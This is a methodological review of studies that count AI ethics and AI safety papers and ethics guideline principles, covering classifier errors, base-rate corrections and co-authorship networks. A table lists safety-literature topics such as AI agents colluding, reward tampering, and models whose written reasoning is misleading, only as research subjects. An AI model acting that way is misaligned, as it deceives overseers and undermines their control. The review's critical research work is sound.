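Markus and colleagues then used a language model to write out each paper's main research question and ran the classifier on these questions. It labeled 12% of them societal. The share was 8% for papers written only by computer scientists and 35% for papers by teams that included social scientists or humanists but no natural scientists. But the share of all societal content produced by computer scientists working without other disciplines rose from 49% in 2014 to 71% in 2024.

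The validation is weaker than an F1 of 0.93 suggests. Half of the 1,002 sentences came from a search for words such as "fairness" and "privacy," so societal sentences were probably much more common in the test than in the corpus. This is a good way to collect enough training examples, but it inflates precision because the classifier had fewer irrelevant sentences to flag by mistake. The research questions are also a different kind of text from the test sentences. Markus and colleagues checked 200 of the questions by hand to see whether the language model had stated them properly, but they didn't check the labels.

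Other problems arose before classification. The software that extracted the papers' sections failed to find the abstract in 86% of papers and the conclusion in 35%, although nearly every paper had at least one usable section. For the topic model, Markus and colleagues kept only nouns, verbs and adverbs, which would remove adjectives such as "moral," "ethical" and "fair." That could matter a great deal for moral philosophy, though it may not for a topic like medical imaging.

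"Societal" also covers much more than ultimate values, since papers on detecting hate speech or reading X-rays would count. The 12% therefore shows that most technical papers are about something other than what AI should value, but not how many are about that question.

### Asking a language model

A language model can classify papers without training examples. The researcher writes definitions of the categories in a prompt, adds a paper's title and abstract, and asks for a label. (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also gave a model full texts.) The model can use context to distinguish "alignment" with human values from "alignment" of photographs.

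*Whose Safety?* classified its 69,290 papers in two stages. First, a cheap language model sorted each paper into AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. Doubtful cases went to ethics or safety, since a later step could remove a paper but couldn't bring one back. This left 8,374 papers. The second stage used a longer prompt of about 4,100 words to judge how central the ethical or safety concern was, and 6,408 papers passed. Using the long prompt only on the papers left after the first stage cut the cost by about 81%.

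Of the 4,226 confirmed ethics papers, 42% were mainly about fairness and discrimination, and 4% about governance and law. The model classified 313 papers (7%) under "normative & philosophical foundations." This is the closest of the 20 ethics categories to work on ultimate values, but it is only a proxy, like FAccT's focus area of nearly the same name. About two-thirds of the ethics papers came from general AI and language processing conferences.

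To check the labels, the team had a model from a different company label samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper after the first stage, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether the concern was central enough, but kappa was only 0.46. One of the researchers then judged 131 cases in which the models disagreed and sided with the original label in 96 of them (73%).

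In the first stage, the human reader disagreed with the original model 18 times out of 30, and each time the model had kept a paper the reader would have dropped, such as one on bias in the statistical sense. The prompt was designed to err in that direction. The check can't show how often both models were wrong together, because no one read a sample of the papers on which they agreed. Language models learn from much the same text, so they may well make the same mistakes. The team also ran its models at a setting that lets answers vary from one run to the next.

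The definitions matter at least as much as the model. *Mind the Gap!*, the study of co-authorship, had classified many of the same papers as ethics or safety, using a keyword search and then a different language model. *Whose Safety?* put 86% of the ethics papers in one of those two classes, but only 37% of the safety papers. *Mind the Gap!* had defined safety to include robustness, while *Whose Safety?* limited it mostly to risks from highly capable systems. Their counts of safety papers therefore cover different subjects, even if neither model made a mistake.

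### Correcting the count of a rare topic

Even an accurate classifier can greatly exaggerate how common a rare topic is. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 papers are about ultimate values. A classifier finds 80% of these papers (a sensitivity, or recall, of 0.80) and correctly rejects 95% of the others (a specificity of 0.95).

| | On the topic | Not on the topic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 490 | 650 |
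| Not flagged | 40 | 9,310 | 9,350 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 650 papers, which gives an estimated share of 6.5%, more than three times the true share. Three-quarters of these papers are flagged wrongly. There are 49 times as many papers on other subjects as relevant ones, so wrongly flagging 5% of them adds more papers to the count than correctly flagging 80% of the relevant ones.

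The reported share has two parts:

reported = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true = (reported + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.015 ÷ 0.75, which is 2%.

The same classifier understates common topics. If fairness made up half the papers, it would report 42.5%, because it would miss more fairness papers than it wrongly added from other topics. Fairness would be 25 times as common as work on ultimate values but would appear less than seven times as common. Uncorrected counts therefore tend to make a rare topic look less neglected than it is. A keyword list that uses the wrong words can make a topic look more neglected than it is, by missing most of the relevant papers and wrongly adding few others.

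The correction could also change the results of Markus and colleagues. Suppose their classifier had a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.94 on research questions, roughly in line with its test scores. The overall share of societal questions would fall from 12% to about 7%. For teams of computer scientists it would fall from 8% to about 2%, and for teams with social scientists or humanists from 35% to about 33%. Teams with social scientists or humanists would still be more likely to study societal questions, and the difference would be larger than Markus and colleagues reported.

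For a rare topic, though, the formula needs a very precise figure for specificity. In the example, the corrected share would be 0.7% if the true specificity were 0.94 instead of 0.95, and 3.3% if it were 0.96. Suppose the researchers estimate specificity by hand-coding 400 papers on other subjects, and the classifier wrongly flags 20 of them. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 8%, which would put the corrected share between zero and a little over 4%.

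Reading the flagged papers works better. If the researchers read all 650, they find the 160 that are on the topic. They then read a random 1,000 of the 9,350 papers that the classifier rejected, to see how many it missed. They would expect to find about four, which suggests that it missed about 40 in all and that about 200 papers are on the topic. Allowing for sampling error, the total could be anywhere from about 170 to 255, or 1.7% to 2.6% of all the papers. This method takes reading 1,650 papers instead of 10,000, and it produces a list of titles that other people can check.

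## Comparing the AI ethics and AI safety literatures

Counting papers in only one field can make a topic look neglected when researchers in another field study it often. Jailbreaking, or tricking a language model into ignoring its safeguards, is an example. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared AI ethics with AI safety and found only 7 papers on jailbreaking or cyberattacks among 1,775 ethics papers, but 82 on jailbreaking among 1,780 safety papers. In contrast, 290 ethics papers and almost no safety papers covered involving affected people in the design of AI.

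The question of what advanced AI should ultimately value could be another such topic. If FAccT and AIES publish little about it, AI safety researchers may be writing about it instead. No comparison of the two fields seems to have a category for exactly this question, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared what the fields write about, and Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compared who co-authors papers with whom.

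### How the two sets of papers differ

The ethics set contains everything in the FAccT and AIES proceedings except proposals for talks and workshops. AI safety has no equivalent pair of conferences, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled the safety set in two parts.

The first part came from an earlier review by the same two researchers, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025). In November 2023, they searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers on AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 2,666 papers, and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then dropped papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no safety motive, or had results that applied only to one narrow use, leaving 383 papers.

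The second part added 1,397 papers from 35 organizations and from individual researchers. The organizations included Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, as well as academic centers such as the Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers and economists worked on humanity's long-run future. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left out blog posts.

A paper is in the ethics set because of where it was published, and in the safety set because of its subject and often its author's employer. Suppose two philosophers write similar essays on what a superintelligent AI should value, and both publish in philosophy journals. If one of them works at the Global Priorities Institute, her essay could count as AI safety, while the other essay probably wouldn't be in either set.

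The second part also changed which AI safety topics ranked highest. In the original 383 papers, the largest group dealt with "noise and outliers," such as wrongly labeled training data, which is partly to be expected from a search for "robust." In the enlarged set, which uses slightly different categories, noise and outliers ranked sixth of eight by number of labels. The largest category was what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call system misspecification, which covers poor model design choices and faulty tests of what a model can do.

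### What each field writes about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for words that were common in one set and rare or absent in the other. They also drew up long lists of risks and remedies, and one of them assigned papers to these categories after reading the titles and abstracts. The table gives some of the clearest differences.

| | Almost only in AI ethics | Almost only in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
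| Words | disparity, injustice, recourse, participatory | catastrophic, backdoor, bugs, out-of-distribution |
| Risks | Software that manages workers; unequal effects of climate change; data collected without consent; conflicts between plural values | AI that improves itself; AI agents that collude; tampering with an agent's rewards; models whose written reasoning is misleading |
| Methods | Design with affected communities; research on the causes of bias | Monitoring a model's written reasoning; tracing the circuits inside a network |

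Most of this fits the usual picture of the two fields, except that conflicts between plural values fall under ethics here. Deciding what an AI should do when legitimate values clash could easily be part of deciding what it should ultimately value. Searching only safety papers for work on what an AI should ultimately value could therefore miss some relevant studies.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also report that AI safety researchers are more concerned than AI ethics researchers with what the world would look like after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. This is plausible, and people interested in the values of advanced AI will probably quote it more than any other finding, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give no count to support it. None of the categories on the published lists covers such a world, and the nearest one in the safety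 set, "forecasting and timelines," has 43 papers. The choice of papers also made the result likely, because FAccT excludes "purely hypothetical" problems and several of the organizations in the safety set existed largely to think about the far future.

Even an exact count of these papers would be only a proxy, because a researcher could describe a world after AGI in detail, including who has work and who holds power, without saying what the AI in it should value.

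The ethics categories have a problem of their own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their broad categories of ethics risks from an earlier list of harms caused by language models. The largest is "discrimination, exclusion, toxicity," and it includes several subjects that have little to do with discrimination:

- moral dilemmas (50 labels)
- moral differences between cultures (26)
- neglect of metaethics and plural moral views (95)
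- moral frameworks that nobody can put into practice (60)
- moral hypocrisy in automated decisions (1)

(Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true.) Together these make up 232 of the category's 2,028 labels, or 11%. A reader who saw only the broad categories would mistake all 232 for research on discrimination.

### Problems that both fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the shared interest in human values as perhaps the most striking overlap between the fields. Researchers in both try to find out what people value, represent it in a form a machine can use, and check that the machine acts on it. In the ethics set, 114 papers dealt with eliciting people's preferences or values. In the safety set, 122 dealt with reward modeling or inverse reinforcement learning, in which software infers people's goals from their behavior.

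Most of this work is about method, so the narrow rule for ultimate-value papers would exclude it. For example, a technique that infers a driver's goals from how she drives would work equally well whether or not her goals were good.

On other shared problems, the fields often have different purposes. Ethics researchers want explanations of AI decisions so that people can understand them and hold someone accountable when a system fails, while safety researchers want explanations so that they can prevent the failure. Both fields also study what happens when the world changes after a model is trained. Ethics researchers usually worry that the model will become unfair, and safety researchers that it will stop working properly. Benchmarks, governance and the origins of training data also appear in both literatures.

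The two sets of papers have become more alike over the years, at least in their language. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh turned titles and abstracts into embeddings and compared them year by year. Safety papers moved toward the average ethics paper more than ethics papers moved toward the average safety paper. They warn that some of the recent change could come from AI writing tools, which make abstracts sound similar.

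### How often papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wanted to know how often two researchers work on the same problem without mentioning each other's field, so they had a language model give every paper two scores from 1 to 4.

The first score, engagement, measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. A paper scores 1 if it never addresses them, 2 if it includes only a passing citation, 3 if they are a major theme, and 4 if they are its central topic. Criticism and praise count equally.

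The second score, integration, measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. A paper gets a 1 if it stays within its own field or treats the other only as an opponent. It gets a 2 if it covers topics from both without connecting them as the concerns of two fields, a 3 if it argues that those concerns are connected, and a 4 if it builds a joint method or proposal.

Together, the scores put each paper in one of four modes.

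| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,392 | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 2.0% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.7% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 0.9% |

In one paper in the coexistence group, researchers had members of the public deliberate about how a language model should behave, then used the results to train it. The paper combined public participation with an alignment method but barely discussed AI safety's main concerns. In the bridging group, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that dividing research into near-term and long-term camps causes confusion and conflict. A confrontational ethics paper called fears of losing control of AI "an extremely premature set of concerns," arguing that AI would first have to work well.

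For the 95.4% figure, the model was instructed not to count use of the other field's topics or methods as engagement. An ethics paper about training chatbots with human feedback would therefore score 1 unless it also discussed AI safety as a field. So the figure doesn't mean that 95% of papers are on subjects only one field studies.

Without similar scores for other neighboring fields, we also can't tell whether ethics and safety researchers ignore each other unusually often. Someone who proposes a new measure of fair lending has no particular reason to discuss AI safety, just as most papers on computer vision probably don't discuss robotics. Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never referred to the other field. More than 1,100 papers did, but only a small fraction of those did much more than refer to it.

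### What the 163 other papers discuss

The 163 papers outside the disengaged group are a natural place to look for arguments about values, because they at least address both sets of concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to code the risks and remedies in these papers and published the results as percentages for each mode, which can be converted back into numbers of papers.

| Subject | Papers | Share of 163 |
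|---|---|---|
| Technical safety measures | 98 | 60% |
| Testing and benchmarks for safety | 88 | 54% |
| Mismatch between AI and human values | 62 | 38% |
| Bias and discrimination | 50 | 31% |
| Catastrophic and existential risk | 21 | 13% |
| Moral uncertainty in AI decisions | 15 | 9% |
| Value lock-in | 3 | 2% |

A paper could have several codes. Three papers were coded for value lock-in, the danger that AI will fix one set of values so firmly that later generations can't change them. Of the codes in this table, it comes closest to the ultimate-value question, because worrying about lock-in only makes sense if some values would be worse to fix than others, or if fixing any would be wrong. The 62 papers on mismatched values are harder to interpret, because many could be about getting today's chatbots to respect their users.

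Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh observed that much of the confrontation between the fields was about how capable AI can become, and less of it was about moral values. One exception was a safety paper that rejected machine ethics, arguing that people need machines to be stable and safe rather than full moral agents. This argument at least partly answers the question of what advanced AI should be like, and coders applying the narrow rule would have to read all of it to decide whether the paper qualified.

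### How reliable the scores and topics are

To check the model's scores, human coders examined papers from the three rarer modes and 100 random papers from the disengaged group. Kappa for the two scales was 0.48 and 0.38, and rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the coders read the model's explanations for its scores.

The first pair of figures is again the better guide. A language model can write a persuasive explanation for a wrong score, and coders who have all read the same explanation are likely to change their scores in the same direction. Some of the increase may well come from coders correcting mistakes that the explanations helped them notice, but kappa can't separate the two effects.

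The random sample of 100 is also too small to show how many engaged papers the model missed. Even if the coders' labels had matched the model's on all 100, up to about 3% of the disengaged papers could still be in the wrong group. Moving those papers, about 100 in all, would raise the total outside the disengaged group from 163 to more than 260 and lower the disengaged share from 95.4% to 92.5%. We can be confident that most papers don't engage with the other field, but the number that do could easily be off by half.

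The topic coding has been checked less. One author did all of it, and no second person coded a sample, so there is no kappa to report. That author saw the papers in random order and the categories in a shuffled list, which protects against some biases but not against consistently misreading a category. A second coder would be very unlikely to overturn the lead of biased decision-making, which has 843 ethics papers, but reading a few dozen abstracts differently could change the result a lot for a category with 40 or 80 papers.

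### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead. They began with 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences: FAccT, AIES, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and nine general conferences on machine learning and language processing.

The study selected papers in two stages. First, a search for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords left 11,831 papers. In a test, the safety keywords flagged 41% of unrelated papers and the ethics keywords flagged 56%. In the second stage, a language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, keeping those mainly about AI ethics or AI safety. This left 6,442 papers, about a fifth of them from FAccT and AIES. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

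But Roytburg and Miller went back to the keywords to label papers as ethics or safety. They called a paper "pure" safety if all its matches came from the safety list, "pure" ethics if all came from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. They labeled authors the same way, by combining the matches from each author's papers.

Some of the keywords are poor guides to a paper's field. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants could count as pure safety. "Testing" and "validation" are also on the safety list, so a paper on gender bias in hiring software could count as mixed.

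Roytburg and Miller then built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together. They measured homophily, the tendency of similar people to associate with each other, as the share of links that join two authors in the same camp. This share was 83.1% overall, 73.5% among links involving a safety author, and 68.2% among links involving an ethics author.

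### Where the mixed authors went

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between authors "exclusively focused" on one field or the other. That can't be right, because they labelled 51% of the authors in the network as mixed, 27% as pure safety and 22% as pure ethics.

In this data, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together. Every paper matched at least one keyword, and that match counts toward the label of everyone who wrote the paper. If a paper matched a safety keyword, none of its authors can be pure ethics. A network of only pure authors would therefore have 100% of its links within camps, and the 16.9% of links that cross between camps must all involve mixed authors.

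The three published percentages show roughly what happened. For every link between the camps, there must be 2.77 links within safety (0.735 ÷ 0.265) and 2.14 within ethics (0.682 ÷ 0.318):

(2.77 + 2.14) ÷ (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

This matches the overall figure exactly, as it should if every author in the calculation had one of just two labels. If the mixed authors had formed a third group, the numbers would have matched only by coincidence. The same check works for a second network, in which Roytburg and Miller linked papers that shared an author and found 71.2% homophily. They probably put each mixed author in the nearer camp, although they don't say so. Someone with eleven safety matches and nine ethics matches would then be labeled a safety researcher, and her work with other safety researchers would count as evidence of a divide.

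With two camps of these sizes, about 51% of links would fall within a camp by chance. The observed 83% still shows a strong tendency, but some of it arises because co-authors share at least one paper, which helps decide both of their labels.

Suppose two co-authors have three papers each, including one they wrote together, and a coin flip decides whether each paper counts as safety or ethics. Each author belongs to the field that has most of their papers. Each has a 75% chance of ending up in the shared paper's field, so they end up in the same field 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), even though neither prefers one field. If they share two of their three papers, they end up in the same field 75% of the time.

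Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors and, separately, by rewiring the links at random. Neither test accounts for the effect of a shared paper on its authors' labels, because both break that connection. A better test would shuffle the labels among papers and then recalculate the authors' labels. The real tendency to stay within a field would probably still appear, but it would look weaker.

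Large teams also have a disproportionate influence. A paper with three authors creates at most three links, while one with 20 can create 190. In the statement that more than four in five collaborations stay within a field, each collaboration is a pair of people, so a few very large projects could account for many of them.

### How much depends on a few people

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on very few people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, then counted how many of these chains passed through the best-connected authors.

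| | Through the top 1% of authors | Through the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Actual network | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| Labels shuffled among authors | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Links rewired at random | 38.3% | 77.0% |

The abstract attributes the bridging to 5% of papers, but this table covers authors. When the ethics and safety labels were assigned at random (second row), the top 5% of authors still carried 86.4% of the chains. Nearly all of the dependence on a few people in the first row therefore comes from the network as a whole, in which some senior researchers have written with many others, rather than from the division between ethics and safety.

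Removing the 400 best-connected authors, about 9% of the total, raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%. This is better evidence that prominent researchers help connect the fields, although they also work on more papers and so have more chances to match keywords from both lists.

The evidence from distances between authors is even less clear-cut. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author were connected, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks. Roytburg and Miller take this to confirm the divide. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were connected within five steps, against 23.6% of pairs of safety authors. An ethics author was therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a random safety author than of another ethics author. AI ethics seems to be loosely connected, perhaps because lawyers, philosophers and social scientists write in small groups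 or alone.

### What the two studies support together

Both studies found that ethics and safety researchers mostly write separately and seldom discuss each other's fields. Their different methods make this finding more convincing, although both drew many of their ethics papers from FAccT and AIES. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that the fields are much less separate in subject matter, especially in work on learning human values.

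Neither study shows why the separation exists. Roytburg and Miller connect it with disputes over whether long-term risks distract from present harms and whether engineers can act on ethicists' demands. Co-authorship patterns also have more ordinary causes. People write with their supervisors, students and nearby colleagues, so a machine learning department will produce many papers without lawyers even if its researchers have no objection to working with them.

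Because of this separation, a count of FAccT and AIES papers can't represent both fields on the ultimate-value question. An author who writes about the values of future AI may have no ties to either conference and may never cite work published there. But adding the whole safety literature to the count would be the wrong way to correct for this.

### Why a safety paper is rarely about ultimate values

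Most safety papers are about making AI work as intended, whatever the intention is. These are some of the subjects that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh coded among the 1,780 papers in the safety set:

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Coping with situations unlike the training data | 217 |
| Methods for evaluating AI | 203 |
| Benchmarks and test environments | 177 |
| Risk assessments and audits | 150 |
| Training models to withstand attacks | 131 |
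| Normative work on value alignment and corrigibility | 81 |

The last row is the most relevant, but it combines two subjects. Normative work on value alignment is about which values an AI should have. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, and researchers can study it without deciding what else the AI should value. Some corrigibility papers are purely mathematical, while others take a normative position, for instance that an AI should defer to people because nobody yet knows which values are right.

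The figure of 81 could also be too low. The coder worked from titles and abstracts and could give each paper at most three remedies, so might have filed an essay on what a superintelligent AI owes to future generations under decision theory or forecasting. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out blog posts, so the count excludes the online forums where safety researchers often discuss such questions first.

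## Counting principles in AI ethics guidelines

Researchers have also counted the moral principles in AI ethics guidelines, and the results look more decisive than any count of papers. In hand-coded samples, transparency, fairness and accountability each appear in most documents, which could easily give the impression that institutions around the world agree on what ethical AI is.

### What a guideline can show

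Guidelines prescribe what developers, employees or lawmakers should do, and their writers usually have to agree on the advice. More than a hundred people contributed to *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a draft from IEEE, a professional organization of engineers. A group that large can agree that AI should be fair much faster than it could agree on what makes a loan decision fair, and a short list of principles lets it avoid the longer discussion.

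Counting documents gives a short guideline the same weight as a long one. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 guidelines and found that Microsoft's covered six ethical subjects in 75 words, while the longest, a later edition of the IEEE document, ran to more than 108,000 words.

Companies may also publish guidelines for commercial reasons. Hagendorff argues that they do so partly to persuade legislators that the industry can govern itself without binding laws. If he is right, a company's list of principles is better evidence of what it thinks the public wants to hear than of what its engineers work on.

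### Eleven principles in 84 documents

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) produced the best-known count. They searched Google and four websites that list guidelines, because research databases don't index most of them, and then followed the references. By April 2019 they had found 84 documents, including 19 from companies and 18 from government agencies. The United States and Britain accounted for 34, and none came from an individual African or South American country.

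One researcher tagged every relevant passage, and 1,180 of the tags concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted these tags into eleven principles. They mention no minimum passage length, so a single sentence was apparently enough for a document to count.

| Principle | Documents | Share of 84 | Some of the words it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | explainability, disclosure, communication |
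| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | bias, equality, inclusion, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 71% | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% | personal information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | 49% | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | consent, choice |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | trust |
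| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | social security, cohesion |

Five principles appear in more than half of the documents, and none appears in all of them. The principles' ranking depends partly on how broad the categories are. "Justice and fairness" covers more than a dozen words, while "trust" and "dignity" cover one each.

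Transparency, the most common principle, may not be a value in its own right. Jobin and colleagues cite the view that it is a condition that helps or hinders other ethical aims. For example, a company could be completely open about a system that harms people.

They also found that avoiding harm appeared about 1.5 times as often as doing good, and suggested that this is partly because people generally give more weight to bad things. A simpler explanation is that their category for avoiding harm includes safety and security, which any engineering firm would list whatever its moral outlook.

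### Later counts

Hagendorff used a stricter rule than Jobin and colleagues, counting a subject only if a guideline discussed it in at least one paragraph. He counted passing mentions only in guidelines so short that they contained nothing else. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21 guidelines he reviewed (81%), and transparency, safety and the common good each appeared in 15.

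The published version of *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) added one document, the 2019 report of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society. Privacy and fairness each rose to 18 of 22 documents, and accountability stayed at 17. Four documents now came from AI Now and two from IEEE, so these two organizations supplied more than a quarter of the sample.

Hagendorff noticed that the most common subjects were those for which engineers have technical fixes, such as software that checks a model for bias. Privacy and fairness fit this pattern, but the common good came up nearly as often and has no such fix.

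The share of guidelines found to include a principle depends heavily on how its category is defined. Jobin and colleagues found solidarity in 7% of their documents, while Hagendorff found it in 48% of his (10 of 21), but his category also covered inclusion, which Jobin and colleagues had put under fairness. Hagendorff's figure for sustainability is also higher, at 71% compared with their 17%, because he combined it with the common good and well-being.

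For *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022), Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues divided 200 documents in six languages among ten readers. They reported transparency in 82.5% of the documents and accountability in 67%, close to the shares Jobin and colleagues had found. *Worldwide AI Ethics* also summarizes a 2020 study by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, who found fairness in all 36 of their documents, privacy and accountability in 97%, and a theme called "promotion of human values" in 69%. That theme included human flourishing but also access to technology.

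The ten readers started with 17 principles and later merged some that overlapped. They added a new one only if it came up more than ten times, so any list of the rarest principles in this study leaves out new ones that came up ten times or fewer. A principle about what advanced AI should value, for example, would not have been added if it had come up eight times.

Corrêa and colleagues also make a denominator error in their review of earlier work. They give Hagendorff's shares as 77% each for privacy, accountability and justice and 68% for transparency, in a sample of 21, but his counts work out to 81% and 71%. Dividing the 2019 counts by 22, the size of his 2020 sample, gives the lower figures.

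The largest of these counts, *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, FAccT 2024), used software. It considered 730 documents and kept the 436 that were accessible, final, in English, about AI ethics and prescriptive. Three of the researchers rechecked a tenth of the documents and reached a kappa of 0.71, using a version of the measure for more than two coders. This kappa measures agreement on which documents to include, not on which principles they contain.

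They then searched for the words that Jobin and colleagues had listed under each principle, which changed the order a great deal. Trust came first, with 279 documents (64%), and justice and fairness fell to 78 (18%). They also counted fairness in two other ways.

| Rule for fairness | Share of the 436 documents |
|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues' words for justice and fairness | 18% |
| "Fairness," "algorithmic fairness" or "bias" | 48% |
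| "Fair" or "fairness" | 72% |

The first list is the longest and ought to match the most documents, so the search must have involved some further condition that Gornet and colleagues don't explain. Similarly, the word "privacy" appears in 305 documents, but only 106 count toward the privacy theme. These theme counts are therefore poor evidence that institutions' priorities changed after 2019.

All these counts are best treated as historical, because there seems to be no comparable count from 2025 or 2026 and the largest corpus includes only documents that earlier studies or lists had already collected.

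### Reading the same documents again

Agreement among studies is weaker confirmation if they used the same documents. Gornet and colleagues checked how much their corpus and twelve earlier collections overlap. They counted 83 documents in Jobin and colleagues' sample and 37 in Fjeld and colleagues', and each count differs by one from the published number.

| Collection | Documents | Also in Jobin and colleagues' sample | Also among the 436 |
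|---|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 37 | 20 | 32 |
| AlgorithmWatch's inventory | 159 | 74 | 114 |
| Tidjon and Khomh | 29 | 3 | 15 |

Hagendorff found fairness in 81% of his documents, as did Jobin and colleagues in theirs. Since 18 of Hagendorff's 21 guidelines were also in Jobin and colleagues' sample, this mostly shows that different readers found fairness in the same texts. Corrêa and colleagues took much of their sample from an inventory kept by AlgorithmWatch, an NGO. It contains 74 of Jobin and colleagues' documents, so Corrêa and colleagues probably read most of those too.

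The best independent check is a 2022 study by Lionel Tidjon and Foutse Khomh, which also ranked transparency first. It covered 29 documents, only three of which Jobin and colleagues had also counted. The small sample makes this modest support, but it is stronger evidence than another count of the same guidelines would be.

Combining the collections doesn't solve the problem either. Of the 436 documents, 360 are also in a list that the Council of Europe compiled. If the people who made the earlier lists overlooked some kind of guideline, it would be missing from the larger corpus too.

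### Did the guidelines ignore AGI?

In 2019, Hagendorff wrote that the most striking omission from the 21 guidelines he reviewed was "the danger of a malevolent AGI or existential threats." He said none of them discussed it, but at least four do.

- The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is a list of 23 principles developed around a conference. The 21st calls for planning to reduce "catastrophic or existential risks," and the 22nd calls for strict controls on AI that improves itself.
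- OpenAI devoted most of its Charter (2018) to AGI. Under "long-term safety," it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.
- The IEEE draft has a seven-page chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence. The second version has one as well, according to an outline on the website Explore AI Ethics (2017).
- The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report, describes a scenario in which machines far outpace people and leave them "extinct at worst." The council concluded that such concerns should have little effect on current policy, but it had to discuss them to reach that conclusion.

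These four were likely places to find the subject, so they are no guide to how common it was in the other 17.

Hagendorff's coding rule explains only part of the mistake. The Asilomar principle on existential risk is one sentence long, so it would not meet his requirement of a full paragraph. But he made an exception for very short documents, and the whole Asilomar list has only 646 words. He ticked 12 subjects for Asilomar, several of which get no more than a sentence there, so the same exception should have covered existential risk.

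A narrow reading of "malevolent" would help a little, because OpenAI was worried about a careless race and IEEE about unintended behavior, and neither concern requires an AI with ill will. It wouldn't help with "existential threats," because the Asilomar list explicitly includes existential risks.

The design of the table is a more likely cause. It has no row for AGI or existential risk, so the zero comes from a statement Hagendorff made in the text rather than from a count of empty boxes. The table has a row for "safety, cybersecurity," which he ticked for both Asilomar and OpenAI. A reader who had filed these documents' warnings about advanced AI under safety could later remember no separate discussion of AGI. This is a guess, but the mistake is easy to make when a subject has no category of its own.

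In the 2020 version, Hagendorff still wrote that AGI "is not discussed in the guidelines." This claim was broader than his earlier one, even though the sample still included OpenAI's Charter, which names AGI 12 times. He had changed his opinion of the omission, however, and now listed it among those that "can be justified," because the technology was "purely speculative," though he added that guidelines could consider prohibiting some research on it. Corrêa and colleagues later repeated the finding in their list of blind spots in AI ethics.

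Even with the zero corrected, these guidelines are not about what advanced AI should ultimately value. The last Asilomar principle comes closest, calling for superintelligence to serve "widely shared ethical ideals" and to benefit all humanity. The IEEE draft recommends the same norm in nearly the same words and credits it to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, so the two documents are hardly independent.

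Both passages are about the ends of very capable AI, so they meet the first two conditions of the narrow rule for ultimate-value papers. They don't meet the third, because the writers endorse an answer without arguing for it or comparing it with others. The Future of Life Institute even lists "What set of values should AI be aligned with" among the questions that funders should pay researchers to study.

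### What the 7% for AGI measures

Gornet and colleagues included AGI among the themes they searched for. A table in their paper lists a value of 0.07 for AGI, 0.48 for fairness and 0.51 for regulation. They call these values "co-occurrences" and give no unit. The most natural reading is that each value is the share of the 436 documents that match a theme's keywords, which would mean about 31 documents for AGI, 209 for fairness and 222 for regulation. The value for AGI and fairness together is 0.05, so most of the documents that match AGI would also match fairness.

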